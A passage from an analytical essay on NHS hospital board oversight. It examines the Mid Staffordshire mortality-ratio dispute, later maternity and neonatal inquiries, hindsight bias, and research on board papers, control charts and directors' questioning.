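The first check compared the trust's crude death rate (deaths as a share of all admissions) with a national range. The paper gave rates of 1.5% and 1.3% for the last two years, against a range of 1.5% to 3.0%. Moss concluded that the trust had no obvious major problem with its overall mortality. But a crude rate does not allow for how ill the patients are, so a hospital with many minor cases can have a low rate even if its emergency patients die unnecessarily. Francis reports Jarman's calculation that, among patients admitted without an appointment, the trust's crude rate was 9% above the national average in the first year and 30% above in the second. Jarman also thought that the 1.3%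 should have been 1.9%. By November the trust's own slides gave an overall rate of 1.94%, against 2.02% for England.

For the second check, staff went back to the notes of patients who had died in the two groups with the highest ratios. They reviewed nine of the 14 deaths coded as fainting and changed six of the codes, then reviewed six of the 11 deaths coded as abdominal pain and changed all six. These were real errors, and they supported the coding explanation. However, the reviewers checked only whether the codes were right, when they could also have used the notes to check whether the patients had received good care.

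The explanation became more definite as people repeated it. In July, Yeates wrote to the regional health authority that Dr Foster had confirmed the trust was at the low end nationally for mortality. The company had only supplied crude rates. Its co-founder, Roger Taylor, told the inquiry that it had meant them as a warning against taking comfort from a normal crude rate, but accepted that it had not said so explicitly. Two doctors then told the executive group that coding had been "established" as the cause. From that point, Francis writes, the trust consistently told others that it had no problem with mortality. He puts Yeates's errors down to a poor understanding of the statistics and does not think Yeates meant to mislead.

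### The dispute about the measure

The trust had reasonable grounds to doubt the ratio. The figure for the same year had risen by 13 points within weeks, and Dr Foster apologised for how it had handled the change. In its letter, Dr Foster suggested only one possible cause, weak coding. The Department of Health publicly warned against judging safety by a single measure. A rival company, CHKS, wrote to all trusts criticising the method. Sir Ian Kennedy, the former chair of the Healthcare Commission, told the inquiry that the ratio was not widely accepted at the time as a predictor of poor performance.

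The regional health authority had several trusts with high ratios, and it paid two researchers at Birmingham University, Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed, to examine the measure. In June 2008 they reported that incomplete coding had "seriously undermined" the ratio at Mid Staffordshire and one other trust. They also found that ratios tended to be higher where dying people had less care outside hospital, since more of them then died on the wards.

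Lilford and Mohammed's main objection was that adjusting for risk assumes a given factor carries the same risk at every hospital. If one hospital records diabetes in every patient who has it and another records it only in the sickest, the same code describes different patients, and adjusting for it can make the comparison worse. They called this assumption the constant risk fallacy and judged the Dr Foster ratio "not fit for purpose".

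Jarman defended the measure by pointing out that the trust's ratio had been significantly high in almost every quarter since 1996. In 2005/06, 13 of the 56 diagnostic groups were significantly high and none was significantly low. Dr Foster calculated the ratio in three ways and got 127, 116 and 120. Taylor thought it extremely unlikely that coding alone could explain the excess. In the version of the figures with 878 deaths, complete coding would have had to raise expected deaths by about 26% to explain it. Every hospital makes coding errors, so the trust's errors would have mattered mainly to the extent that they were worse than other hospitals'.

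Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Jarman was defending his own method, and Lilford and Mohammed had published a critique of such comparisons in 2004. Francis declined to choose between them, partly because the argument would continue whatever he concluded. He also found nothing to suggest that the Birmingham researchers had lacked independence.

He argued instead that the trust and the regional authority did not need to settle the dispute before checking on patients. If a credible source told the owner of a nuclear power station that it might be leaking radiation, the owner would look for a leak before questioning the source. The trust could have corrected its codes and reviewed its care at the same time. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, an analyst at the Healthcare Commission, wrote in a December 2008 email that however the trust coded these patients, they were still dying of something. Correcting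 a code might only move excess deaths from one diagnosis to another.

This seems right, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. The comparison with a power station makes the choice look easier than it was, because no single reading could have shown the trust whether its care was bad. Somebody would have had to read notes, watch wards and talk to patients. But the Birmingham study shows what such a review could find. At another trust in the region, George Eliot, reviewers examined the notes of 231 patients who had died despite being at low risk. They found concerns that might have contributed to the death in 69 cases, or 30%, and concerns that had caused it in seven more. At Mid Staffordshire the study covered two groups of diagnoses with ratios of 109 and 113, rather than those with the highest ratios. It was also unfinished, because the researchers could not recruit enough nurses to collect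 the data.

The authority's board nevertheless treated the Birmingham report as good news. One non-executive director said it should "give comfort to patients" choosing a hospital.

The ratio fell from 113 to 92 in 2008/09, and Yeates cited a lower figure, 88, as an achievement. Deaths dropped from 946 to 818 that year, while expected deaths rose from 836 to 888. If expected deaths had stayed at 836, the ratio would still have fallen to about 98. But coding had also changed, and by late 2008 Mid Staffordshire was one of only five trusts in England that coded more than a quarter of care as palliative. This raised the expected number of deaths. The number of cases with a broken hip coded as the main diagnosis fell by 70%, and the ratio for broken hips fell from 259 to 93.

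Jarman suspected manipulation, but the trust's coding manager denied it and said she was correcting a badly run department. Francis did not find that anyone had acted dishonestly, but he thought the episode showed that gaming was possible. He concluded that a bad ratio should always lead to a review of care, and that a good one offers little reassurance unless someone independent has audited the data.

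### Why the estimate of 1,200 deaths is contested

After the Healthcare Commission reported, newspapers wrote that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily. The larger number spread widely. On the day the public inquiry reported, Full Fact itself wrote of failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths" between 2005 and 2009.

Numbers of this size come from subtracting expected deaths from actual deaths, and the result depends heavily on the years covered and the version of the model. The table that Jarman gave the first inquiry shows a difference of 1,197 over the twelve years from 1996/97 to 2007/08, with the last three years accounting for 492. In the revised table that he gave the public inquiry, the same three years account for 400.

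Even 400 is not a count of people whom better care would have saved, because the model cannot show whether a particular death was avoidable. It compares a hospital with the national average, so some of the "excess" may reflect coding, patients' illnesses or chance. The excess can also understate avoidable deaths, because the average includes any that happen in hospitals generally. A hospital with a ratio of 100 may therefore still have many. Jarman agreed that only an expert review of all the relevant case notes could show how many deaths were avoidable. Francis concluded that it would be "unsafe" to infer any number, or even a range, from the statistics.

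Most of the evidence of poor care came from people describing what they had seen, so doubt about the number does not weaken it. The dispute over the ratio probably made this easier to forget.

### The leaders' own accounts

Yeates wrote that he had taken over a failing organisation. It had no risk register, its complaints process was inadequate, staff did not report clinical incidents, and clinical audit, in which doctors check their work against agreed standards, was ineffective. A major deficit then came to light in a year when the NHS had to balance its books. He said he had replaced an ineffective executive team, built new systems and cut hospital infections by 70%. He thought the Healthcare Commission had ignored improvements he had already made or started.

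The chair, Toni Brisby, also thought the trust had been turned around. She said that for an organisation of 3,000 employees this "could never have been an overnight process". The medical director, Dr Val Suarez, accepted that the trust had not moved fast enough, but pointed out that there was an awful lot to do at once.

These accounts deserve some weight. An external investigator found that Yeates had a case to answer for serious failings in leadership, but accepted that he had inherited very difficult problems and made significant progress with some of them. Francis rejected the campaigners' description of the board as duplicitous and believed that the whole board had acted in good faith. But he noticed that the problems Yeates and Brisby said they had inherited were remarkably similar to those that inspectors and new managers found at the end of their time in charge. He thought the board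 had often treated the start of a process, such as appointing a chief executive or setting up a committee structure, as if it had solved the problem.

The list of inherited faults also undermines the claim that nobody could have known. A board that knows that its staff do not report incidents and that its complaints process does not work has no reason to be reassured by hearing of few serious problems. The trust's weak reporting made it more important for the board to look for problems in other ways.

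Several directors told the first inquiry that the criticism was unfair. Dr Wall, a non-executive director, denied that there had been a systemic failure and, when asked, agreed that the complaints probably reflected individual nurses not doing their jobs properly. An executive said that she and her staff would have been highly unlikely to miss problems as bad as those the Healthcare Commission described. Francis called this denial. The directors were right that some care in the hospital was good, but nobody had disputed this, and it did not excuse neglect on other wards.

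It is harder to say what Yeates knew. A fellow director described him as a hard worker who arrived at six in the morning and walked round the wards before starting his day job. The same director could not tell whether bad news had not reached Yeates or whether he had kept it quiet. Francis thought it difficult to understand how Yeates could have read the complaints and remained unaware of systemic failings. The walks evidently did not lead him to correct those failings, either because he did not see them or because he did not act on what he saw.

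### How overseers reassured one another

One non-executive director, Mr Bell, said he still could not understand why the board had been unaware of the problems. So many organisations had scrutinised the trust, he said, and none had found "even a glimmer of evidence". There was truth in this, but most of those organisations had relied on the trust or on each other.

The regional health authority met the trust in May 2007 and was reassured, because the trust's managers were well prepared and seemed to take the ratio seriously. The authority's director of nursing later admitted that it had not checked whether the trust was carrying out the plans it described. The local primary care trust, which paid for the hospital's services, lacked the expertise to judge the figures. It accepted the assurances that trusts had given the regional authority and waited for the Birmingham study.

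In June 2007 an official at the regional authority rated the trust red for quality and safety because of its mortality ratio and infections. Seven other trusts in the region received the same rating for quality. That October, the regulator Monitor, which was deciding whether to make Mid Staffordshire a foundation trust, interviewed the authority. According to Monitor's minutes, the authority's finance director said there were no concerns about quality, though he told the inquiry he doubted he would have put it that way. Nobody at the interview mentioned the ratio or the study that the authority had commissioned because of it. The authority's chief executive, Cynthia Bower, pointed out that the ratio was public and that Monitor was equally able to assess it.

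The Healthcare Commission held some of the most worrying information, its alerts about particular diagnoses. It planned to tell the regional authority about them on 12 November 2007, but the meeting was cancelled, and the authority learned of them only at the end of January 2008. The trust had received the alerts and did not pass them on. The commission had reason to be cautious, because the method was new and coding probably did explain some of the alerts. Still, a week before Monitor's decision [...]

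## Later hospital inquiries, and the limits of hindsight

Since Francis reported on Mid Staffordshire in 2013, several more inquiries have described boards that felt reassured while families or doctors were warning of danger. Most concerned maternity units or the care of newborn babies. Not all of them show a failure to learn from Mid Staffordshire, because the harm at Morecambe Bay, in north-west England, happened between 2004 and 2013, and nearly all of that period came before the Francis report. East Kent (2009 to 2020), the Countess of Chester Hospital (2015 to 2018) and Nottingham (mostly 2012 to 2025) are better tests of whether boards learned from it.

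### Morecambe Bay

Bill Kirkup, a doctor, led the investigation into failures in maternity care at Furness General Hospital in Barrow, one of several hospitals where the Morecambe Bay trust ran maternity units. *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015) identified 20 cases of significant or major failures of care there, associated with the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies. He concluded that different care would have been expected to save one of the mothers and 11 of the babies.

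The trust's comfort came more from managers treating incidents as unconnected than from any single figure. The unit had five serious incidents in 2008, which is not a startling number for a trust with thousands of births a year, and each had its own explanation. Kirkup saw the same faults in them, including poor clinical skills, failure to recognise risk, and bad relations between midwives and doctors.

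One warning came from James Titcombe, whose son Joshua died in November 2008, nine days old, of an infection that staff had failed to treat. He pressed the trust and its regulators for years. Another came from Dame Pauline Fielding, whom the trust had commissioned to review its maternity services. She submitted her report in March 2010, according to the Morecambe Bay Investigation's *Summaries of completed interviews* (2014). The trust showed the report to few people, and Monitor had not seen it when it made Morecambe Bay a foundation trust that October. The review did little good while so few people had seen it, even though commissioning an outside review looks like problem-sensing.

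Kirkup's panel also reviewed cases at the trust's other maternity units, which few inquiries do. It found serious concerns about clinical practice only at Furness, according to the government's announcement, *Morecambe Bay Investigation report published*. Serious failures were about four times as common there as at the unit in Lancaster, a comparison quoted in Virtual Lancaster's *Furness General Hospital*. Experts who review any hospital's deaths will find some poor care, so a count of failures is more informative when compared with a count from elsewhere. Any figure for the whole trust would also have combined Furness with better units.

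### East Kent and the comfort of ordinary births

Seven years later, Kirkup's *Reading the signals* (2022) reported on maternity units in Margate and Ashford. His panel assessed 202 cases and judged that the outcome could have been different in 97 of them if care had met national standards. Kirkup criticised the trust for taking comfort in the great majority of births that ended without harm to mother or baby.

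The statement was true, but it would be true of almost any maternity unit, including a very bad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound unit with 1,000 births a year can expect five babies to die and an unsound unit of the same size can expect ten. Their survival rates would be 99.5% and 99%, and both would look excellent on a dashboard.

Counting deaths is better than counting survivors, but the count still varies by chance. If deaths occur independently, a board that investigates whenever it sees eight or more deaths in a year will investigate the sound unit in about 13% of years and miss the unsound unit in about 22%. Pooling three years and investigating at 22 deaths cuts both error rates to about 5%, but by then the unsound unit has had, on average, 15 more deaths than it should have.

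This is why reports from families and professionals matter so much in maternity care. A family may know after one birth that nobody came when they called for help. In East Kent, the family of Harry Richford, who died a week after his birth in November 2017, had to press for a coroner to investigate his death, which the hospital had recorded as expected. The coroner later found it wholly avoidable. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had already warned the trust in 2016, in a review the trust had requested, that some consultants were not doing ward rounds or coming in when on call.

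In *Our response to the report*, East Kent Hospitals accepted that its board and senior managers had missed at least eight opportunities to tackle the problems effectively. Kirkup's phrase for the trust's conduct, "looking good while doing badly", is close to the 2013 definition of comfort-seeking, which emphasises managing outside impressions. He also wanted better measures of maternity outcomes that could distinguish real changes from random variation. Both candour and better measures seem necessary, since a candid board could still be misled by the survival rate.

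### What executives at Chester did with the consultants' concerns

At the Countess of Chester Hospital, senior doctors on the neonatal unit suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies, and two of them took their warning to the board. A jury convicted her in 2023 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others. She maintains her innocence, some medical experts dispute the convictions, and the body that examines possible miscarriages of justice is considering her case. Lady Justice Thirlwall, who chaired the public inquiry into how the hospital responded, did not assess Letby's guilt (Axadle, *Inquiry finds some of Letby's murders could have been prevented*).

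Thirlwall's report, published in September 2026, faulted the hospital's governance because news of babies' deaths did not regularly reach the directors in 2015/16. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, managers did not enter the deaths in the hospital's risk register until July 2016, and then scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients. The entry mentioned "an apparent increased mortality", but counsel to the inquiry said in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* that the registers did not record the consultants' concerns about deliberate harm.

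The Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Extra-ordinary Board of Directors (Private) Minutes* (2016) record the board's private meeting on 14 July 2016. The medical director said that deaths on the unit had risen from between one and three a year to eight in 2015. He presented data suggesting that the unit had been busier and short of nurses. Dr Stephen Brearey, the unit's lead consultant, replied that neither staffing nor the severity of the babies' illnesses could account for the rise. The unit met the nursing standard 50% of the time, against a national average of 64%, but a unit in nearby Warrington met it only 20% of the time. Brearey's colleague Dr Ravi Jayaram said that the babies who died were not the ones the doctors had expected to die. The chair accepted that staffing and severity of illness did not explain the deaths.

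By that point, the board had lost its most reassuring explanation, but it still had a plan. The unit would stop admitting babies who needed intensive care, the nurse would work under supervision, the hospital would improve security, and a royal college would carry out a review. One non-executive director, Mr Wilkie, asked why it was not appropriate to involve the police and how confident the trust was that the measures removed all risk. The chief executive answered that the executives would monitor the unit weekly. Francis had criticised the Mid Staffordshire board for the same habit of treating a new process as a solution.

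This board is easy to judge too harshly. Jayaram said that the paediatricians thought the measures so far were proportionate, and Brearey said that they were open to the external review. Jayaram also said that the only alternative was to go straight to the police, who would want hard evidence. A non-executive director with no medical training had little basis for challenging executives and doctors who seemed to agree.

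Still, there was less agreement than there appeared to be. The chief executive told the board that the clinicians were unanimous, but Jayaram spoke later in the meeting of a "majority view". When Wilkie asked whether monitoring the nurse would rule out further problems, Brearey replied that it would not do so completely. Jayaram worried that the review might reach no conclusion and amount to a delay. He had also asked for one of his contributions, which may have been the most important moment of the meeting, to be left out of the minutes. The minutes, though detailed, therefore do not fully show which warnings reached the directors.

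The trust did not contact the police until May 2017. In the meantime, executives had the consultants apologise to the nurse in writing.

Thirlwall strongly criticised the executives but said much less about the board's own responsibility. Chris Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, objects to this in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026). He points out that the NHS code of governance makes the board ultimately responsible for failures in the quality of care, and that Wilkie showed that challenge was possible. But he concedes that non-executives typically work three or four days a month and rely on executives for information.

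The two positions fit different periods. Until the July 2016 meeting, the directors were mostly uninformed, which resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. After it, they knew that the deaths were unexplained and that doctors suspected a colleague, so it is fair to judge the decision they made. Ham seems right about the second period, although the doctors' apparent agreement weakens the case against the non-executives.

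Two recommendations in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* correspond to these two periods. One would have a trained member of staff report to the board on neonatal data at least every six months. Under that rule, a report covering Chester's eight deaths in the second half of 2015 should have reached its directors early in 2016. The other is a protocol for suspicions of deliberate harm. Managers would have to act on any suspicion raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it. They could decline to act only if the suspicion was obviously irrational or malicious and they recorded that judgement.

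The protocol would reduce the effect of managers' reluctance to know, because their disbelief would no longer be a reason to wait. But it also means hospitals will sometimes remove an innocent nurse or doctor from the ward, and colleagues may then hesitate to voice uncertain suspicions.

### Nottingham and the national investigation

Donna Ockenden, a midwife, published her review of maternity care at Nottingham University Hospitals in June 2026. According to Coates-Walker and Mills (2026) in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, nearly 2,500 families had come forward by the time it closed, making it the largest maternity inquiry in NHS history. They trace its origins to a small group of bereaved families. NHS England set up the review in 2022 to replace a regional one that the families no longer trusted. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Donna Ockenden's independent review of maternity services*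 reports that the review identified potentially avoidable harm to 444 mothers and 76 newborn babies, and a pattern of ignored concerns from families and staff.

In 2025 the government set up a separate investigation of maternity and neonatal care across England, led by Baroness Amos, which reported in 2026. Its team read trusts' documents and concluded that boards were not "sufficiently curious", according to Mondaq's *Amos Report*. This is the most direct of the recent findings about boards, and it applies beyond a single notorious hospital. But it rests partly on documents, and minutes rarely include every question a director asked, so a board could have been more curious than its minutes show.

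Amos also counted 895 recommendations made between 2014 and 2025, about 75 a year. Thirlwall reviewed three decades of NHS inquiries and found that most of their recommendations had never been put into practice. The similar failures that recurred after 2013 are therefore little evidence of whether the recommendations would have worked. They do suggest that issuing more recommendations is a poor way to make boards attentive, particularly where these add to the "priority thickets".

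### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Everyone who wrote these reports knew the outcome of the events they described. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of such knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In his first experiment, people read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account stopped before the war ended and listed four possible outcomes. One group was given no outcome, while each of four other groups read that a different one of the four had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

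| Outcome | Average estimate by people told no outcome | Average estimate by people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All the groups had read the same facts, and at most one of the outcomes could be true, yet people thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. They also gave more weight to details that fitted that outcome. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, but they could not fully do so. Even a conscientious judge would therefore find it hard to set the bias aside.

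An inquiry, much like Fischhoff's informed groups, begins with knowledge of the outcome. It starts with the deaths and works backwards through the files, so a letter that was one of several hundred that year stands out as the one that mattered. Chester is an unusually clear example. If a court quashed Letby's convictions, many people would think better of the executives who hesitated to call the police, even though what those executives knew on 14 July 2016 would be unchanged.

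Thirlwall's standard partly avoids this problem. She holds that suspicion was enough to require action whether or not it was correct, so decisions can be judged by the information available at the time. Records from the time also help. Wilkie asked about the police while the outcome was still unknown, so his question can't be dismissed as obvious only in hindsight. The same is true of the royal college's warning to East Kent in 2016. Hindsight bias weakens claims more when they say leaders "should have noticed" a pattern nobody had yet pointed out to them, such as the common faults in Morecambe Bay's five incidents.

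### Warnings in hospitals that never had an inquiry

Perrow objected that accident investigations leave out similar organisations where nothing went wrong, and this problem would remain even for a judge free of hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 100 hospital trusts have a disaster, and that all five had ignored warnings from staff. If 40 of the other 95 ignored similar warnings, about 11% of the trusts that ignored warnings had a disaster (five of 45). If only five of the others ignored them, the figure is 50% (five of 10), but inquiries into the five disasters would produce the same findings in both cases.

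The difference between 11% and 50% is large, but at either figure a board would be justified in finding out more, because checking a complaint takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a disaster. It would not be justified in assuming the worst about every trust with angry staff.

How governments choose what to investigate also distorts the record. Bereaved families campaigned for the inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, Morecambe Bay and Nottingham, which unsurprisingly found that the families had been right. Governments seldom hold inquiries when families are mistaken, or when harmed patients have nobody with the time and stamina to campaign for them. The record therefore probably makes families seem more reliable sources of warning than they are on average. It may also omit failures that outsiders cannot see.

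### The Keogh review as a partial check

A better test would choose hospitals by a set rule, before anyone knew whether they had failed, and then inspect them. The review led by Sir Bruce Keogh, NHS England's medical director, partly did this in 2013. He chose 14 trusts because their death rates had been higher than expected for two years running on one of two national measures. Large teams of doctors, nurses, patients and managers studied each trust's data, then visited, held meetings for the public and for staff, and returned unannounced, including at night and at weekends.

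The teams found some good care at all 14 trusts, but found that no trust provided consistently high-quality care. Some wards had too few nurses, especially outside normal hours. Keogh also criticised boards for making poor use of data and for failing to grasp how much they could learn by listening to patients and staff. Regulators put 11 of the 14 trusts into special measures, which meant closer supervision and outside support. One was George Eliot, where five years earlier the Birmingham researchers had found concerns about care in many of the case notes they read.

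These results support Francis's view that a bad mortality ratio is a reason to investigate. But Keogh called it "clinically meaningless and academically reckless" to use such ratios to count avoidable deaths.

The 14 trusts were not a random sample, however, and Keogh inspected no comparison group with average death rates. A team of experts that spends several days and nights in any large hospital will probably find a ward short of nurses and a board that could listen better. The teams also knew that the trusts had been chosen for their high death rates, which gave them a reason to expect problems. If Keogh had also inspected 14 ordinary trusts and kept the teams from knowing which were which, he could have shown how much more often the high-mortality trusts had serious problems.

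Choosing hospitals by death rates also misses failures that those rates do not capture. East Kent was not among the 14, although harm in its maternity units dated back to at least 2009.

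## What boards read and ask: studies of papers and meetings

Keogh criticised hospital boards for making poor use of data, but the papers those boards received did not make the data easy to use. Board papers are useful evidence because trusts publish them and researchers can count what they contain without relying on anyone's memory.

### Charts that hide chance

Schmidtke and colleagues (2017), in *Considering chance*, searched the board papers of 30 randomly chosen English hospital trusts for charts about quality and safety. They coded whether each chart helped the reader to allow for chance, either with error bars, which show the uncertainty around a figure, or with control lines, which mark the range in which a figure usually moves. Of the 1,488 charts, about 50 per trust, only 88 (6%) had either feature. They found that only six of the 72 charts with control lines stated where the lines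 were set, so readers of the rest could not tell how unusual a point outside the lines would be.

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a line at its average and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies. An unchanged process would normally produce only movement within the limits. A point outside them probably has a specific cause, which somebody should look for. Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming promoted the method for factories in the 1930s.

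An imaginary hospital averages nine infections a month. If infections occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of nine, or three, so the limits are 0 and 18. Six infections one month and 13 the next are both well within the limits, though the rise looks alarming. If the hospital's dashboard turns red above ten infections, it will be red in about 29% of months even though nothing has changed. The control chart would give a false alarm on the high side about once in 400 months.

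Colours can also hide a real change. If a smaller hospital averages four infections a month and its dashboard turns red only above 15, a month with 12 infections is green. On a control chart, the upper limit would be ten, so the 12 would stand out. Red-amber-green colouring can cause false alarms as well as hide real changes because it compares a figure with a target and ignores how much the figure normally varies.

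The problem grows with the number of indicators. Suppose a board follows 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of turning red when nothing is wrong. The chance of no false reds is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64% every month. The table compares this with the false-alarm rate for limits at three standard deviations, which is about 0.27% if the figures follow a normal distribution.

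| Independent indicators | At least one false alarm, 5% each | At least one false alarm, 0.27% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 13% |
| 75 | 98% | 18% |

Real indicators are not independent, since a bad winter can affect waiting times, infections and deaths together. False reds would therefore tend to cluster, with more clear months in between, but their average number would stay the same.

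A false red can do harm even though it makes the board look. A manager usually has to explain it, and can usually find a plausible explanation. The figure will probably be better the next month because very bad months are rare, but to the board this looks like proof that managers found and fixed the cause. After a few years of this, directors may come to believe that reds go away without the board doing anything.

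Control charts can also give false comfort. If the imaginary hospital's average rises from nine infections a month to 12 and stays there, only about 4% of months will exceed the limit of 18, so the board might wait two years for a warning. Analysts therefore add other rules, such as counting a run of seven or eight points on the same side of the average as a signal. The limits are also calculated from the hospital's own record, so a hospital with consistently poor care can have a steady chart. Its board would need figures from other hospitals to see the problem.

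### Teaching boards to read variation

NHS Improvement, a national body responsible for raising standards, responded to findings like these with a training programme called Making Data Count. From November 2017, its trainers used each hospital's own data to teach board members for about 90 minutes, and analysts, clinicians and operational staff for a day.

*Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten trained hospitals with ten similar untrained ones. It examined one set of board papers from each hospital before the training and another at least six months after it. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others.

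The results varied widely. One trained hospital's board papers had no control charts among 70 charts before the training and 58 among 81 afterwards, while two others had none before or after. At another trained hospital, the number of control charts fell from 52 to 47, but their share of all charts rose from 45% to 70% because the papers contained far fewer charts overall. Having fewer charts may itself have helped the directors. One of the untrained hospitals gave its board 643 charts on the first occasion and 687 on the second, none of them control charts.

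The trained hospitals already used more control charts at the start. They had heard about the programme through social media, email and word of mouth, so they may also have been keener to change. Kudrna and colleagues did not study what the boards decided or what happened to patients. They cite a French randomised trial in which surgical departments that used control charts had fewer adverse outcomes, but those departments had three days of training, ready-made charts and structured meetings, and their staff treated the patients themselves. Boards are much further from patient care, so the trial gives little idea of how large the benefit would be if they used the charts.

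The method has since spread to financial reporting. HFMA's *Reading between the lines* (2023) describes a finance report at Oxford University Hospitals that opened with five control charts of monthly income.

### What non-executive directors ask

*Interaction between non-executive and executive directors* (Sheaff, Endacott and colleagues, 2015) is based on observations of three consecutive board meetings at each of eight NHS trusts in 2008–9, more than 80 hours in all. Four trusts provided hospital care and four mainly paid for care. The researchers sorted the non-executives' contributions into six types by the practical response each speaker seemed to want.

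| Type | What the speaker wanted | Example | Number (of 266) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Encouragement for existing work | Praising a report and the work with partners | 23 |
| Lesson-seeking | Practical lessons from past events | Asking why a bowel infection had become so much rarer | 11 |
| Diagnostic | The cause of a problem or success | Asking why almost half of patients waited more than 31 days | 50 |
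| Option assessment | A judgement about which course was better | Asking what it would cost to screen all patients for a resistant infection before surgery | 73 |
| Strategy-seeking | Proposals for future work | Asking how the board would know that changes were lasting | 62 |
| Requesting fuller reports | More information about current or recent work | Asking for a separate orthopaedics report each time | 47 |

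Sheaff and colleagues call strategy-seeking the most frequent type, although option assessment was more frequent in their own counts. The two types together make up half the contributions, and Sheaff and colleagues conclude that these boards took an active, strategic part in decisions rather than rubber-stamping them.

That seems fair, but the six types do not line up with comfort-seeking and problem-sensing. One director told executives that the board cared far more about what patients were complaining of than about the process for resolving complaints. The researchers classified this as option assessment, though it is an excellent example of problem-sensing. The "supportive" type included a question about whether executives were content with the delay between an incident and the report on it. Strategic questions can be searching, but the Mid Staffordshire board thought strategy was its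 whole job, and a board can discuss the future for hours without learning how last month went.

The non-executives also make few contributions, roughly one every 18 minutes between them, though the coding method undercounts these somewhat.

Requests for fuller reports made up 23 of 71 contributions at the two hospital trusts that were applying for foundation status, but only two of 68 at the two that already had it. Perhaps the applicants' directors were more inquisitive, or perhaps they wanted the regulator to see them asking. With two trusts in each group, the difference could also be due to personalities or agendas. The researchers noticed something similar with complaints, which could suddenly attract great interest if they "reflected poorly on the organisation".

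Some directors did challenge a flattering record. One asked for the minutes to mention difficulties as well as successes in meeting infection targets. At one trust, non-executives regularly visited wards and had a slot on the agenda to report what they found.

Executives responded agreeably to non-executives. They noted requests, promised to chase overdue actions or offered to discuss matters outside the meeting, and in a few cases supplied missing information on the spot. In 24 meetings, the researchers never saw an executive openly challenge a non-executive's intervention. But the researchers did not study what happened in the organisations afterwards, so they could not distinguish a promised report that exposed a serious problem from one that nobody read.

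### Meetings with an audience

Part of each board meeting takes place in public, which gives everyone a reason to perform for an audience. An earlier study, cited by Sheaff and colleagues, described the meetings of a board that commissioned mental health services as largely a ritual, in which people told stories about who they were and kept the organisation together.

Chambers, Smith and colleagues studied six hospital trusts for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*. They describe one public board meeting as "very stage managed", with no questions from the public and little cross-questioning. At a meeting of the trust's governors directly afterwards, the executives answered a wide range of questions, so the board meeting alone would have given an observer a poor idea of how much scrutiny they faced. Non-executives offered little challenge at two of the other trusts.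 Discussion was livelier at the remaining three, but nearly always congenial.

A quiet meeting is hard to interpret. The directors may be incurious, or they may have already debated the issue in a committee. Sheaff and colleagues saw the private part of meetings at only five of their eight trusts, and two of the hospital trusts refused them access. Directors may also ask more questions, or gentler ones, when a researcher is taking notes. Minutes, such as the 793 sets collected for the NHS culture study, avoid that problem but leave out tone and much of the discussion.

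### Grading boards

In *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) studied the boards of 15 NHS organisations, 12 of which provided hospital care, between 2014 and 2016. They watched two public meetings at each organisation, read board papers and held 65 interviews with board members at eight of the organisations. One researcher then rated every organisation as high, medium or low on eight dimensions, including its use of data and the way directors questioned each other. Five organisations rated high overall, two rated low, and the rest fell in between.

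At the highly rated organisations, directors tended to look at different kinds of information together, such as staffing levels, staff wellbeing and patients' experience. The chair of one made unannounced visits to wards, and its chief executive read every complaint letter. Directors of another visited high-performing organisations and brought back ideas.

The low-rated organisations seemed more complacent to the researchers. Executives brought over-optimistic forecasts or put a "positive spin" on poor results, and non-executives sometimes didn't challenge them. At one organisation, a newly appointed chair told an executive that the board wanted realistic thinking, not "wishful thinking". At another, the quality committee had too few members to make decisions at three meetings.

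In the highly rated organisations, medical and nursing directors explained why trends had occurred and added what they had learned on the wards. But at an organisation rated between medium and high, a director of nursing talked at length about her closeness to frontline care in a way that discouraged further questions. Non-executives without clinical training may find such talk particularly hard to challenge, because it sounds like soft intelligence.

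The ratings have some weaknesses. Boards scored higher if they left detailed scrutiny of quality to a committee and discussed only what it escalated, and highly rated boards sometimes took the committee's report "as read". This is efficient when the committee is good, but an observer in the public seats would see much the same thing if the committee were missing something. One organisation rated high overall scored between low and medium for involving patients and no better than medium for its use of data. The characteristics that Jones and colleagues found in mature boards also overlap heavily with the items they used to define maturity, so the association between the two is unsurprising. They did not test whether patients fared better under the highly rated boards.

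Six of the organisations were taking part in a programme to help boards improve quality. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues later judged, in *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention* (2018), that two of the six had transformed their processes.

### What boards changed after Francis

The public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire gave boards a strong reason to look harder at care. Thorlby, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Francis Report*, examined the first year's response through 53 survey replies, 48 interviews at five trusts, and board papers from 37 trusts. Many trusts had begun collecting their own data on wards, often in real time, and some had set up reviews by colleagues, which sounds like problem-sensing. But the trusts also reported more demands from outside bodies for assurance about quality, and some found collecting and validating the data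 onerous. In his foreword, Francis worried that some respondents still believed Mid Staffordshire had been unique.

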